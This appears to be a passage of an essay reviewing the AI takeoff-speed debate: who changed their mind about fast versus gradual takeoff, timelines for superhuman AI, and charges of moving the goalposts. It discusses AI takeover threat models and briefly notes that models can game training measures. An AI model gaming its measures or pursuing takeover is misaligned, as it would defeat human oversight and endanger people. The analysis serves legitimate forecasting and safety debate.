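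Yudkowsky may have conceded less than some readers have claimed. One took a later tweet of his to mean that he had been wrong about the time, difficulty and expense of getting from one level of capability to the next. The reader then withdrew this interpretation as sloppy, but noted that Yudkowsky's subsequent tweets seemed consistent with it. The tweet is too ambiguous to be much evidence that he changed his mind about takeoff.

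In 2025 he and his colleagues restated their position more formally in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Soares and Yudkowsky. They wrote that AI with human-level generality was likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. They cited board games and protein structure prediction, where AI had spent little or no time at the level of top professionals. In Go, they pointed out, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year.

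Yudkowsky had used much the same examples in 2021. By 2025, AI coding assistants had spent four years improving within the human range, and their progress is a better guide to how AI might take over AI research. An argument that relies on Go should explain why progress in programming was so much slower. The essay still assumed a fast takeoff. Its authors were uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

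Yudkowsky said in the argument over Barnett's essay that the success of deep learning had made him more pessimistic overall. This is a change in his view of alignment, and it doesn't show whether he now expects a faster or slower takeoff.

Under the spending threshold he set in 2021, the growth of AI investment should have moved him slightly towards Christiano, but he could have made an update that small without anybody noticing. A condition with a clear threshold is therefore of limited use in checking whether someone has kept their word, unless they also publish their starting probability.

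### Does the 2025 book still need a fast takeoff?

Critics and defenders of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disagree about how much its argument depends on a sudden leap. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Collier found the book less coherent than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing and complained that they hadn't fully explained some of its premises. She originally described its scenario as "FOOM", the field's slang for AI that improves itself explosively in a very short time. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she withdrew that word as inaccurate but still held that the scenario needed a radical break.

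MacAskill thinks sudden, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. In a passage quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, he accepts that AI able to automate AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or years, but contrasts this with the "days or seconds" that Yudkowsky had once entertained. A transition lasting months would still be extremely fast for governments, so MacAskill's disagreement with the book is partly about how much people could do in that time.

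The book's central argument can do without a leap, because even a small gain in ability could give an AI its first real chance of taking over. But if its authors once thought that a break made catastrophe more likely, then giving up the break should lower their estimate:

chance of catastrophe = (chance of a break × chance of catastrophe with a break) + (chance of no break × chance of catastrophe without one)

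Suppose someone thinks a break is 70% likely, and that catastrophe is 95% likely with a break and 80% likely without one. Their overall estimate of catastrophe is about 91%. If years of steady progress then lower their probability of a break to 20%, that estimate should fall to 83%. If it stays at 91%, they must have become more pessimistic about something else, or they never thought a break made much difference. Soares can reasonably say that he has several independent reasons for pessimism. But then evidence about takeoff speed can't change his conclusion much, and his critics need to argue about what would happen without a break.

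Soares's recent public statements concern timing and risk. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he gave better-than-even odds that humanity has less than ten years left. He made the decision about his retirement savings about ten years ago, long before today's models, so it shows how consistent he has been and isn't a response to recent evidence.

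His estimate is now close to Christiano's, who thinks a takeover within three years is about as likely as not if development continues at full speed. The two men could agree on the danger and still disagree about whether AI will become that dangerous in a sudden leap. The account of the past year that Yudkowsky and colleagues published in September 2026 has elements of both views. They write that ordinary programmers began using agents for software tasks that took hours, which is the kind of intermediate usefulness Christiano predicted. They also write that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability at the level of a nation-state, which sounds more like the kind of surprise Yudkowsky expects.

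### Kokotajlo, Cotra and the others

Kokotajlo is the clearest case of someone revising their timelines. He leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz says the project's timelines "have shrunk dramatically". ronbodkin (2026) reports in *AI Takeoff* that its median date for AI that outperforms top experts across white-collar work is now July 2027.

That date depends heavily on how quickly AI acquires good research judgement. ronbodkin divides this judgement into choosing small experiments whose results will still hold at full scale and telling whether a better score will be worth anything in real use. The second skill is much harder to train because feedback is slow and models can game the measure. His model reaches expert-dominating AI in June 2027 if both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, but in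 February 2029 if the second improves by only half a standard deviation.

In both versions, AI research speeds up because gains compound, and no missing piece suddenly makes the whole system work. The earlier date is therefore compatible with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's pictures of takeoff. Mowshowitz adds that many of the November revisions seem to correct an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, the size of these revisions is a poor measure of how much METR's report should have changed anyone's mind.

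Cotra has changed how she measures takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) argues that even people who doubt the risk now often expect AGI within ten years. She suspects that many of them also expect AI to take a very long time to transform the physical world, so the remaining disagreement is largely about takeoff speed. She asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "two" expects a much slower takeoff than someone who answers "a hundred".

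This measure avoids part of Yudkowsky's objection to GDP. A regulator can keep a better battery off the market for years, but the design would still count as progress in battery research. The measure also gives the two camps something to forecast before a takeover, if AI reaches this level without immediately becoming uncontrollable. Cotra proposed it as a better question and didn't present it as a change of mind.

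The other participants' positions have shifted less. Krakovna came to treat a discontinuity as an optional premise, and in December 2025 Shah conceded a point about behaviour, not ability. Ngo's and Karnofsky's doubts about Soares's argument could serve as a baseline for later changes. Barnett mostly argued that other people should change their minds.

| Person | Date | What they said | Kind of change |
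|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | Progress had gone further from Hanson's view than he expected | Conceded a point, but moved away from the continuity camp |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | Christiano had come out ahead on EfficientZero | Conceded a point |
| Yudkowsky | 2023 | Deep learning's success had made him more pessimistic overall | Moved a probability, without giving a figure |
| Christiano | After the July 2025 contest | AI had won Olympiad gold | Conceded a point |
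| Hubinger | November 2025 | The danger from models that only predict text had fallen from 5–10% to 1–5% | Moved a probability |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence has perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year | Changed his timelines |
| Kokotajlo's group | November 2026 | AI that outperforms top experts will probably arrive sooner than it had thought | Changed its timelines |

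### The charge of moving the goalposts

Each camp has accused the other of protecting its view by reinterpreting it after the fact. Mechanize, a company Barnett co-founded, makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares in an essay that *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces with comments. The company has a stake in the dispute, since its critics say its work will destroy the world. But its complaint that the AI safety community has no standard argument to answer raises a real difficulty, because a critic who refutes one version of the case may be told that the real argument is a different one.

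*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes a critic with a more specific complaint, that people defending the case for doom "constantly vacillate" between claiming that something is true and claiming that it would be true even if AI improved gradually. An apparent example is that Yudkowsky once considered timescales of "days or seconds", but defenders of a later book say it doesn't assume FOOM.

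Yudkowsky had answered part of this charge in advance. In September 2021 he complained that whenever he sketched a concrete scenario, people treated it as the "lynchpin" of his whole worldview and thought any small deviation would refute him. He said he offered such scenarios only to show that early versions of a technology needn't have early versions of its effects. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, which grew partly out of conversations with Kokotajlo, gives another defence. It argues that people often confuse discontinuous progress with fast but continuous progress, and that separating the two helps explain an apparent shift in the arguments for AI risk.

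A third defence is that the decisive period hasn't begun. One commenter wrote that everybody in the old debate expected progress to speed up abruptly only once AI could do AI research and improve itself. The commenter found the smoothness of progress so far "mildly surprising", but didn't know of anyone who had made strong predictions about it.

These defences mostly answer the charge of inconsistency, since someone can believe in a break and also argue that the danger would remain without one. They do less to answer the charge that the view is hard to test. A prediction of "days or seconds" could turn out to be wrong, but *The Problem* says only that superintelligence would follow "quickly", which could mean a week or two years. If the transition took 18 months, readers wouldn't know whether that prediction had come true.

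Yudkowsky made the opposite accusation against the continuity camp in 2021, writing that people can always find a step in a process that was continuous on some level. AlphaGo, for example, added little to what it inherited from earlier AI, but those earlier programs didn't form a smooth line on a graph of Go-playing ability. If the continuity camp can choose what to graph after seeing the result, it never has to count anything as a jump.

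One reader of the published chats counted eight cases that Yudkowsky had cited as sudden progress: the difference between humans and chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, AlphaFold 2, GPT-3, the transformer and Google's AI chips. The reader thought the last five had plausibly looked continuous at the time, though some were debatable. Christiano had disputed the examples of AlphaGo, the transformer and the chips. Nobody had agreed beforehand how large a step in any of these fields would have to be to count as sudden.

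Christiano's defence is that he put a number on AlphaGo's lead over the trend, raised it when he found it was too low, and kept asking for bets on future events. In Yudkowsky's favour, the reader remembered the first two of his examples, and probably the aeroplane, from earlier arguments. The reader also thought Yudkowsky had already cited some of the others on Twitter as evidence against Hanson. But citing an event after it has happened isn't predicting it, and Yudkowsky may still have picked some examples because they looked like jumps in hindsight, which is as much of a problem as dismissing them in hindsight.

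The continuity camp faces a harder test if AI becomes superhuman soon. In one discussion of the 2018 definition, a commenter suggested that takeoff had already begun, but under conditions quite different from those people used to model, because AI's abilities had turned out more uneven than anyone expected. Another replied that the conditions were what mattered. Christiano had expected AI powerful enough for perhaps 50% annual growth to arrive years before AI powerful enough for 100%, and the world clearly hasn't changed that much. So any takeoff now under way is one Christiano would have called fast. This seems right to me, and would still be right even if every graph of AI's abilities turned out to be smooth.
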